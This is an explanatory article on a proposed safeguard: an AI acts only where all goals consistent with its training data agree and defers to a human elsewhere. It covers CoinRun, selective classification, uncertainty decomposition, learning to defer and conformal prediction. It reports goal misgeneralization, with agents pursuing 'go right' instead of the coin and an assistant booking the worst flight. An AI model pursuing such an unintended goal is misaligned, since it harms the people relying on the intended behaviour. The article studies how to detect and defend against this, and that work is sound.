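# Acting only where consistent goals agree: disagreement regions, KWIK learning and abstention

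## The proposal: act where consistent goals agree, ask elsewhere

A machine-learning system infers what to do from a finite set of examples, which usually fits more than one goal. Two such goals can require the same behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour in a new one. One proposed safeguard is to keep every goal that fits the data, let the system act where all those goals require the same behaviour, and have it ask a human everywhere else. Much of the mathematics predates concern about AI goals. In 1957 C. K. Chow was studying classifiers that may decline to answer, and in 1977 Tom Mitchell described the set of all hypotheses that fit a body of data.

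The usual illustration comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. A character starts at the left edge of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that its behaviour earns more of a numerical reward. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

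The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the training data could not distinguish them. Which goal the network learned therefore depended on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture and training algorithm. A third goal, "go to the wall", also fitted the training data, and the researchers tested for it with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached this wall, it carried on to the right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall. A single training run had produced two components with different goals, and neither goal was the intended one.

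Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the requirement that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave in a way that fits some other goal. A system has a goal in this sense if an observer can describe its behaviour as performing a certain task well, whether or not anything inside the network represents that task.

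The moved coin is still the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how misalignment can arise. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that a trained agent may end up pursuing the wrong goal whenever its training environment leaves open which of several goals is meant. Other researchers try to predict which goal the agent will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how far the training pipeline predicts behaviour, using agents trained with over 100 different pipelines and each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

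Better training data can help, but someone has to know what to vary. In CoinRun, agents pursued the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. But Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. In their example, a scheduling assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic that Alice meets her friends in restaurants. Its designers would have had to think of a pandemic in advance to vary this. A system that looks for disagreement among goals might find the neglected feature by itself.

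### Terms, on the example of CoinRun

Suppose a CoinRun agent can learn one of four rules for choosing a move: get the coin, go right, go to the wall, or stand still. The set of functions a learner considers, here these four rules, is its *hypothesis class*. In other problems, the class may contain rules for labelling pictures, or reward functions. A *consistent hypothesis* is a member of the class that fits all the training data, and the *version space* is the set of all consistent hypotheses. "Stand still" never earns a coin, so the first successful level eliminates it. The other three rules remain consistent with any number of ordinary training levels.

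The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two consistent hypotheses give different outputs, and the *agreement region* is the rest. Here an input is what appears on the screen and an output is a move. In a level where the coin sits on a high ledge halfway along, all three surviving rules give the same moves up to the foot of the ledge, which are to run right and jump over the monsters. Those screens are therefore in the agreement region. The screen at the ledge is in the disagreement region, because one rule gives climbing as the next move and the other two give running on.

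*Abstention* means declining to predict or act, and the usual symbol for it is ⊥. *Deferral* is abstention that hands the decision to a human or other expert; where an agent can ask such an expert what to do, the expert is its *mentor*. An agent that can abstain needs two scores, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both. Let g(x) be 1 on inputs where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. Then

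coverage: Φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R = E[loss · g(X)] / Φ

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system handles by itself, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs. An agent that acts on 90 of 100 screens and makes the wrong move on 9 of those 90 has a coverage of 0.9 and a selective risk of 0.1. Both numbers depend on which inputs the agent sees. On the original CoinRun levels, the three surviving rules always agree, so an agent that abstains only when they disagree has full coverage. Moving the coin lowers its coverage even though the agent is unchanged.

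Most of what follows depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the true function, or the intended goal, is in the hypothesis class. In the example, this holds if the designers want only the coin, but fails if they also want the monsters left unharmed, because no rule on the list covers that.

### The central argument

The case for acting on agreement takes three lines:

1. The intended goal is one of the consistent hypotheses.
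2. On this input, all consistent hypotheses give the same answer.
3. So the intended goal gives that answer too, and acting on the answer is acting on the intended goal.

The agent does not need to identify the intended hypothesis. The argument also does not assume that new situations resemble the training data, which makes it interesting for goal misgeneralization. Unanimous answers remain correct when the environment changes, as long as the first line holds, though the agreement region can shrink.

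El-Yaniv and Wiener turned the argument into a strategy in which a classifier picks any consistent hypothesis and rejects every input on which the version space is not unanimous. If the labels are noiseless and realizability holds, selective risk is zero. They also proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero risk with certainty has higher coverage. If a strategy answers on an input where two consistent hypotheses differ, at least one of them contradicts its answer. That hypothesis also fits the data and may be the truth, so the strategy can't guarantee zero risk. A learner that requires certainty should therefore ask on exactly the inputs in the disagreement region.

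An example from Shah and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand, although its hypothesis class is infinite. An assistant books flights for Alice and models her as scoring each flight by its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, with an unknown weight θ on each. Twice in the past Alice has taken a non-stop night flight. On both occasions she passed over a cheaper night flight with one stop and a daytime flight with one stop at about the same price. With the prices in the example, her choices amount to three constraints:

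3θ_cost ≥ θ_stops

θ_night ≥ θ_cost + θ_stops

θ_cost + θ_night ≥ θ_stops

Alice's real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. But the weights (1, −5, 2) also satisfy the constraints. An assistant that picks them books expensive night flights, and in the test case it chooses the worst flight available.

An assistant that kept the whole version space would instead ask when offered a day flight and a night flight that are otherwise identical, because the two sets of weights disagree. But it could book a non-stop night flight over a one-stop day flight at the same price without asking, even though Alice has never faced that comparison. Adding the last two constraints cancels the cost term and leaves θ_night ≥ θ_stops, so every consistent set of weights ranks the non-stop flight at least as high.

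### How the idea entered AI safety

In AI safety, the proposal grew out of work on value learning at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a system that learns what to value from labelled outcomes, with happy people rated high and suffering people rated low. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system that acts on it might build animatronic dolls. Soares concluded that a safe learner has to identify plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no training data and ask its operators about them. Soares and Benja Fallenstein listed the same task as an open technical problem in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, calling it "ambiguity identification".

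*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists *inductive ambiguity identification* as the first of its eight research topics. The problem is to detect automatically when the training data leave the right answer open, and to query the user only then. The paper illustrates this with a story about the US army, which supposedly trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, the network did suspiciously well because it was measuring brightness: all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one.

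The writer Gwern collected many versions of the tank story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. In some versions the network separates tanks from empty forest, and the feature it actually relies on may be the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. Gwern traces the legend to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. The story is therefore not evidence about neural networks, but it works well enough as a thought experiment. A learner that held both "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness" would output ⊥ on a bright picture of an American tank and ask for a label. Taylor and colleagues found the closest formal match in KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a framework for learners that may abstain a limited number of times but may not err.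 They added that efficient methods existed only for simple hypothesis classes and that the guarantees depend on realizability.

In 2022, Shah and colleagues combined the two strands in one of several possible defences against goal misgeneralization. The system would represent all the functions that do well on the training data and defer to humans where those functions disagree. Their one-paragraph discussion ends with three difficulties. The computation is demanding, requiring unanimity may make the system too cautious, and averaging over the functions by probability depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

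### Five conditions

The three-line argument is valid. Whether it makes an ambiguous goal harmless in a real agent depends on five conditions.

The set of candidate goals has to include the intended one. If "get the coin" is missing from the list of rules in CoinRun, the remaining rules, "go right" and "go to the wall", agree at the ledge, so the agent runs past the coin without asking. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk based on the 2016 agenda, lists realizability as one of the main problems with KWIK learning, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner and the real world is unlikely to be among them.

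The system also has to represent the set, at least approximately. It can list four rules, but it can't list every setting of a large neural network that fits a training set, so in practice people train several networks on the same data, an *ensemble*, and treat them as a sample. This sample can be lopsided. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. If every network in an ensemble favours colour in this way, the ensemble will seldom show that shape was also a possible goal. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a related failure, in which a classifier meant to detect tanks has learned to detect brightness instead and asks about images of intermediate brightness. The answers refine its brightness boundary without testing whether tanks are the right concept.

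The agent also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. Under the *unanimity rule*, it acts only if every consistent hypothesis gives the same answer, so a single odd hypothesis can force a question. In the flight example, the weights (1, 1, 2) satisfy all three constraints but describe a traveller who enjoys paying more and enjoys stops. Because of this hypothesis, the assistant must ask whether Alice would like an extra stop at the same price and time of day. A *weighted rule* lets the agent act once hypotheses holding enough probability agree. This would let the assistant act despite that hypothesis, but safety would then depend on the probabilities someone assigned at the start.

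The agreement region has to be large enough for the agent to be of use, since an agent that asks about everything has no errors either. For finite hypothesis classes, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

Φ ≥ 1 − (1/m) · (ln 2 · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ))

where |F| is the number of hypotheses and |X| the number of possible inputs. With ten hypotheses and a thousand examples, the formula gives at least 99% coverage at 95% confidence. The bound assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, which is just what fails when someone moves the coin. And for infinite classes there may be nothing to guarantee: El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which straight-line classifiers in the plane, after any finite number of examples, agree on a region of probability zero.

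Finally, asking works only if the human understands the question, knows the answer and is still willing to give it. Soares worried that a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and ask whether brains matter only long after the programmers had lost interest. Asking can also misgeneralize when it is a learned behaviour. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. Gopher then asked the user "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

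## Choosing what triggers abstention: noise or disagreement

An agent that keeps every consistent goal abstains when those goals call for different moves. Most classifiers that can abstain do so instead when the probability they give to their best answer is too low. The probability can be low because the input does not determine the answer, so that even someone who knew the true rule would often be wrong, or because the training data do not determine the rule. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance, *aleatoric*, and the second, which comes from lack of knowledge, *epistemic*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is doubtful. More data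 would make the 20% estimate more reliable but would not change the 50% chance.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. Write p(y|x) for the true probability of label y given input x. Answering y then costs 1 − p(y|x) on average, so the best answer is the most likely label. Abstaining is cheaper than giving that answer when c < 1 − max p(y|x), or

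abstain if max p(y|x) < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). With two labels and c = 0.2, the system answers when the probability of a positive label is above 0.8 or below 0.2. It does not need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is 0.5 or more, a two-label classifier never abstains, because guessing has no higher expected loss than abstaining.

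Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Inputs whose best label has probability 0.9 produce errors 10% of the time, so knowing how many inputs the system rejects at each threshold is enough to calculate the errors on the rest, without any labeled data.

All of this assumes that the true probabilities are known. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds can help when a classifier is somewhat overconfident about one class, but goal ambiguity can produce much larger errors. At the ledge in CoinRun, a network that has learned to go right may assign a probability of 0.99 to running on when the intended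 move is to climb.

### Splitting the uncertainty

With several hypotheses to compare, the two sources of uncertainty come apart. The usual tool is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. Let M equally weighted hypotheses predict the distributions p₁ to p_M, with average p̄. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual hypotheses represents noise. The remainder, I, is the *mutual information* between the label and the hypothesis, which measures how much the learner would find out about which hypothesis is right by seeing the label. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split is standard in selective prediction and in active learning, where a system chooses which examples to have labelled.

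If two hypotheses both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, their average prediction is also 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each hypothesis alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and all the uncertainty is noise. If one hypothesis instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit, but each hypothesis alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits are the mutual information, which comes from the disagreement between the hypotheses.

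Chow's rule, applied to the averaged prediction, abstains in both cases (for any c below 0.5). Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty might not matter to an agent that is forced to decide. It does matter to an agent that can ask a human. When the hypotheses give 0.99 and 0.01, one answer nearly identifies the right hypothesis, which the agent can then use on other inputs. When both give 0.5, the agent learns only how one toss came out, which doesn't help it predict the next.

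### What a single network cannot show

Mutual information requires at least two hypotheses, and an ordinary classifier is only one. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a single predicted distribution can express noise in the label but not the gap between the prediction and the true distribution. The paper represents that gap by a *credal set*, a set of plausible distributions that is larger when the learner knows less. At the ledge, a network that assigns probability 0.99 to running on has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and Chow's rule lets it act for any c above 0.01. A network that had learned to get the coin would be just as confident about climbing. Neither network's output shows that the other also fits the training data.

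For goal ambiguity, whether more data remove epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although textbook accounts say that more data remove epistemic uncertainty and leave only aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two input regions and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data lie in the first region, where labels are coin flips unrelated to the hidden bit. In the second region, the label equals the bit. The learner has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about a label in the second region, all of it epistemic as measured by mutual information. A million more training examples from the first region would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single label from the second would remove it.

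CoinRun has the same structure. Ordinary levels are the first region, the screen at the ledge is the second, and the hidden bit is whether the designers want the coin or the right-hand wall. Young argues that a system which reports a single number for epistemic uncertainty fails to distinguish between advice to collect more data and advice to collect different data. More data of the same kind can even increase disagreement. In one of Young's constructions, raising the number of training examples from 2 to 32 increased the disagreement at an unfamiliar input by about a quarter.

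Young also analyzes a noisy version, in which labels in the second region match the hidden bit only 90% of the time. The disagreement starts at about half a bit and is at most 0.6^k bits after k labels from that region, which is less than 0.01 bits after ten. Including some data from the second region in training barely reduces the disagreement until its share of the training data reaches roughly one over the number of examples. This may be why a few CoinRun levels with a moved coin corrected the agents so much.

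### When noise and disagreement blur

The definition of a version space assumes that some hypothesis fits all the data, but with noisy labels there may be none. Suppose Alice, who has always preferred non-stop flights, once books a one-stop flight when a non-stop was available at the same price and time of day. She may have clicked on the wrong line, or she may care about something the assistant has missed. If she misclicked, requiring a perfect fit makes the assistant discard her real weights.

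The usual remedy is to keep every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest, which requires deciding how close. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rates of all |F| hypotheses on m examples lie within √(ln(2|F|/δ)/(2m)) of their true values, so keeping every hypothesis within twice that distance of the lowest training error keeps the best one. For ten hypotheses, a thousand examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 11 percentage points. Without noise, the same figures guaranteed at least 99% coverage. With noise, a goal that contradicts Alice's choices 10 percentage points more often than the best one stays in the set and can still make the learner ask questions. A narrower margin means fewer questions but may rule out the intended goal because of the mentor's mistakes. So the learner can't measure disagreement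 without an assumption about noise. KWIK learners avoid part of the problem by predicting the probability of a label instead of the label.

The noise estimate depends on disagreement in turn. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on growing shares of two standard datasets. The real noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of four set-ups the noise estimate started high and fell as the data grew, so the formula was counting some uncertainty from limited data as noise.

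Plentiful data can also make abstention necessary. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, imagine 100 people with identical records, 50 of whom have the attribute a classifier must predict. The data show that the true rate is close to 50%, which rules out both "yes for everyone" and "no for everyone". If the hypotheses are fixed yes-or-no rules, none survives, so there can be no disagreement. If they are probabilities, the surviving ones all agree on about 0.5. A test for disagreement would not trigger abstention in either case, so the agent needs Chow's rule as well.

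O'Neill and Costello built a classifier that abstains only when the evidence rules out both answers. For groups too small to judge, it uses evidence from the larger groups that contain them. They designed it this way partly for fairness, because a confidence threshold abstains most often on small groups. In the Adult dataset, a common benchmark, 37% of non-white people belong to groups of 25 or fewer with identical records, compared with 9% of white people.

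### Criticism of the split

Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when two equally weighted hypotheses are certain of opposite answers. If the learner knows nothing, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.28 bits and the other 0.72 bits count as noise. The objection matters less here than in general, because an agent with two candidate goals should be looking for conflict. But an agent that asks only above, say, half a bit would still act on an input it knows nothing about.

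In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) make the more basic complaint that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They also argue that mutual information is only an estimate, sometimes a very poor one, of the reduction in uncertainty that more data would bring. They instead define the uncertainty of a belief as the expected loss from the best action under that belief. If a mistake has a loss of 1, this is 1 − max p, the same quantity as in Chow's rule. A few cases with two equally weighted hypotheses show how much the choice of measure matters. The last column gives the drop in the expected error rate if the agent learned which hypothesis is right.

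| Probability of "yes" under each hypothesis | Total entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0 |

If two hypotheses assign "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, both favour "yes", so the agent gains nothing by finding out which is right. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the hypotheses favour opposite answers. Mutual information is higher in the first case, so an agent that asks only when it exceeds 0.15 bits would ask when the hypotheses agree and act when they conflict. Comparing the answers that the hypotheses recommend, as the definition of the disagreement region does, is a better way to decide when to act.

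The two estimates are also hard to separate in practice. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a large 2024 benchmark in which the noise and disagreement scores ranked the images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.88. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that disagreement estimates become almost random once the labels contain appreciable noise. Some evidence suggests that the two can be separated. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes models that compute the two scores in separate parts. Their disagreement score tracked the models' errors, and their noise score tracked disagreement among human annotators where the dataset recorded it.

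Even a perfect measure of disagreement would miss mistakes that all the hypotheses share. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on 13 datasets with real inputs and artificial targets, so they could calculate the correct uncertainty. Most methods followed the spread of the hypotheses more closely than the expected error of the prediction. When a model is too simple for the data, which is the realizability problem, the spread can be small while the prediction is badly wrong.

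### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on abstention. When a human takes over, the price depends on how good the human is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that a system which wants as few errors as possible should defer when

max p(y|x) ≤ P(expert is right | x)

A system that is 70% sure should hand the case to an expert who is right 90% of the time on such inputs, but keep it if the expert is right only 60% of the time. If asking the expert carries a penalty c, the system should defer only when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by at least c. When the expert is always right, this is Chow's rule. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) connects deferral to an imperfect expert with Chow's rule in a similar way, by applying the rule to a distribution tilted according to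 the expert.

The expert may know things that are missing from x, so deferring can help even in noisy cases. Someone who can interview the 100 people with identical records might tell them apart. Mozannar and Sontag give a network one extra output for "defer" and train it on examples that include the expert's own answers, so that it can defer on cases the expert handles well and concentrate on the rest. Most such methods assume that the expert's reliability is constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops this assumption, because people tire, and lets the decision to defer depend on the expert's recent record.

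These methods guarantee a low average loss. Training can't minimise the number of errors directly, so it minimises a smoother substitute. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, collects proofs that if the substitute loss comes within ε of the best value that the hypothesis class allows, the true loss comes within f(ε) of its own best value, for a known increasing function f. Older results showed this only in the limit and for unrestricted classes. Both losses are averages over the training distribution. In the original CoinRun levels, going right is never a mistake, so deferring would not lower the loss of a network trained there, and the network would learn to act everywhere, including at the ledge.

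Abstaining also differs from asking in the feedback the learner receives. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* by Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), a learner that abstains incurs a loss of c and never sees the true label. In each round, it chooses one of K pairs, each consisting of a predictor and a rule for abstaining. Over T rounds, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best pair by at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K), even if an adversary picks the inputs. With ten pairs, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.2, this is about 219, or 0.02 per round. The bound does not limit which rounds the errors fall on or how serious they are, and the best pair still serves the wrong goal if all ten do.

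### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer by a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the truth. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describes a simple version for n labelled examples:

1. Fit a model on half of the examples.
2. For each example in the other half, compute a score for how badly the true label fits the model, such as 1 minus the label's predicted probability.
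3. Sort these scores and take number ⌈(1 − α)(n/2 + 1)⌉ from the bottom as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With α = 0.1 and 99 scores, the cut-off is the 90th smallest. An agent can act when the set contains one label and ask when it contains several.

If the new example comes from the same distribution as the others, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model. Statisticians call this *marginal coverage*, which is different from the share of inputs that a system answers. It is an average over all inputs, so an agent that acts only on one-label sets can have an error rate well above α when it acts. Suppose that α is 10%, that 80% of inputs get a set with every label in it, and that the other 20% get a single label that is wrong half the time. The sets contain the true label 90% of the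 time, but the agent's selective risk is 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also explain why no method can give a useful guarantee of this sort for each individual input when inputs vary continuously.

Moving the coin breaks the assumption of a common distribution. Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for inputs that have become more or less frequent, but not for a kind of screen that never occurred in training. The scores usually come from a single network, so *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) says that the size of its sets is likely to reflect mainly noise. At the ledge, a network calibrated on the original levels would return the one-label set "run on".

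Full conformal prediction comes closer to detecting goal ambiguity, but it takes more computation because it refits the model once for every candidate label of the new input. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference in size between its prediction sets and those of the split version is directly related to epistemic uncertainty, partly because it reflects how easily the model can be fitted to each label. The same test works for a version space. If a learner can add either "climb" or "run on" as the label for the ledge screen and still fit all its data, the screen is in the disagreement region.

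## Computing the region where hypotheses disagree

Trying each possible label in turn, as at the ledge in CoinRun, works for any hypothesis class. With two labels, + and −, the test has three steps:

1. Add the new input to the training data with the label + and search the class for a hypothesis that fits everything.
2. Repeat the search with the label − instead.
3. Abstain if both searches succeed. If only one succeeds, answer with its label.

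El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that this two-fit test abstains on exactly the disagreement region. If both searches succeed, they have found two hypotheses that fit the original data and differ on the new input. Conversely, if two consistent hypotheses differ on the input, both searches succeed because each hypothesis satisfies one of them. If both searches fail, no hypothesis fits the original data, so with noiseless labels the realizability assumption is false.

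The learner only needs a way to find a hypothesis that fits a given dataset or to establish that none exists, so it never has to list the version space, which may be infinite. This is a standard problem for classifiers that separate the two labels by a straight line, or by a plane in more dimensions. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite an algorithm whose running time grows as mr³, where m is the number of examples and r is at most the number of features plus one. For richer classes the search may be intractable, and for neural networks a failed search doesn't prove that no fit exists.

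### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis is a threshold t that labels numbers positive if they are at least t and negative otherwise. If the largest negative example is 0.42 and the smallest positive example is 0.45, any threshold between them fits, and the disagreement region is the gap between them. The input 0.43 could take either label, so the learner abstains. The input 0.6 must be positive, because only a threshold above 0.6 would label it negative, and that would contradict the positive example at 0.45.

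With n training points drawn uniformly from the line, the nearest points above and below the true threshold are each about 1/(n+1) away on average. The expected gap between them is therefore about 2/(n+1), unless the threshold is very close to an end of the line. With 99 points, the learner abstains on about 2% of new inputs.

Now suppose every test input falls between 0.42 and 0.45. The learner abstains on all of them, so coverage drops from about 98% to zero, but it still makes no errors. Unanimous answers are correct however the test inputs are distributed, but the 98% coverage holds only if they come from the same uniform distribution as the training points.

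If the learner receives the label each time it abstains, the gap shrinks, but an adversary who chooses the inputs can always pick another one inside the remaining gap. For this reason, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) use thresholds in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* as an example of a class that is easy to learn on random inputs and impossible to learn on adversarial ones.

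### Reliable learning and active learning

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) call a learner reliable if the program it outputs answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and is never wrong when it answers "yes" or "no". Since a program that always answers "I don't know" would qualify, they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program gives that answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

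One example is a simplified version of the tax authority's definition of a dependent. The definition is too complicated to learn from examples all at once, so a teacher breaks it into subconcepts, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one per lesson. The learner keeps every formula that fits a lesson and answers only if the remaining formulas agree on every subconcept. If they don't, the learner knows which subconcept they disagree on and can ask the teacher for more help with it.

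Requiring unanimity increases the number of examples this scheme needs. Suppose there are l lessons with K candidate formulas each. Rivest and Sloan use enough examples to make every surviving formula wrong on at most a share ε/(lK) of inputs. The survivors of one lesson can then disagree on at most ε/l of inputs, and those of all the lessons together on at most ε. A learner that kept just one formula per lesson would only need each formula's error to be at most ε/l, which takes about 1/K as many examples.

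Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, used the disagreement region to choose which labels to ask for. They started from the part of the input space where misclassification is still possible, which Atlas, Cohn and colleagues (1990) had described as the "region of uncertainty" in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*. In their *selective sampling*, the learner goes through unlabelled inputs and asks for a label only when an input falls inside this region. It can label the other inputs itself, because all the consistent hypotheses agree on them.

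With a threshold in the middle of the line, such a learner asks for about 14 labels in the first 1,000 random inputs and about 27 in the first million. It ends up with the same version space as if it had asked for every label. As Hanneke notes in *Activized Learning* (2011), a label from outside the region would give the learner no information. So when an agent acts where its goals agree, it learns nothing about which goal is right from being told it acted correctly, and only the answers to its questions can shrink the disagreement region.

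In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener used the same region to decide which inputs a trained classifier should reject. They suspected a formal connection with active learning but did not prove one. Later work showed that, without noise, the abstention rate after m training examples falls roughly as 1/m on the same problems where selective sampling needs exponentially fewer labels than ordinary learning. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) extended this equivalence to noisy labels. So as long as inputs keep coming from one distribution, an agent that rarely has to abstain also needs few answers to reach that point.

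### Why no error-free rule can answer more

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no error-free rule has higher coverage than the two-fit test by constructing a problem on which any rule that abstains less can make an error.

Suppose a deterministic rule never errs, whatever the true hypothesis and the distribution of inputs. Suppose also that, after seeing a sample S of m different examples, it answers on an input x where two consistent hypotheses differ. At least one consistent hypothesis, h, gives x the other label. Now construct a problem in which h is the truth. Each of the m training inputs has probability (1 − ε)/m, and x has probability ε. A new sample matches S exactly with probability

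((1 − ε)/m)^m

which is small but positive. Since h fits S, the labels match too. The rule then gives the same answer on x as before, and this time the answer is wrong. This contradicts the assumption that the rule never errs. An error-free rule can therefore answer only in the agreement region, and the two-fit test already answers on all of it.

With ten examples and ε = 0.1, the probability in this proof is about 3 in 100 billion. The theorem therefore applies only to rules that must be right with certainty, and a rule allowed to fail once in a billion runs could have higher coverage.

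El-Yaniv and Wiener also analyse a compromise in which the learner picks one consistent hypothesis f, always answers in the agreement region, and answers elsewhere with probability α. The learner's selective risk is α · R(f)/Φ, where R(f) is f's error rate on all inputs and Φ is coverage. In the threshold example, a guess in the middle of the gap is wrong on about 0.5% of inputs. Setting α to one half raises coverage from 98% to 99%, with a selective risk of about 0.25%. But this low risk depends on the distribution of inputs. If every input falls between the guess and the true threshold, the learner answers half of them and gets all of those wrong.

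### How much the learner will abstain on

For a finite class, the bound on abstention grows with the number of hypotheses, whereas the bound on an ordinary classifier's error grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, any consistent hypothesis errs on at most 1% of inputs, but the unanimity rule is only guaranteed to classify 30% of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no analysis could improve the abstention bound by more than a constant factor. In their worst case, hypothesis i labels input i + and every other input −, so each negative example eliminates at most one hypothesis. Goals of the form "get the coin, except in level i" have this structure.

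Infinite classes need a different measure. The *disagreement coefficient*, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, compares how far hypotheses are from the truth with how much of the input space they dispute. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a share r of inputs. Then

θ = the largest value of P(disagreement region of B(r)) / r, over all r above some small r₀

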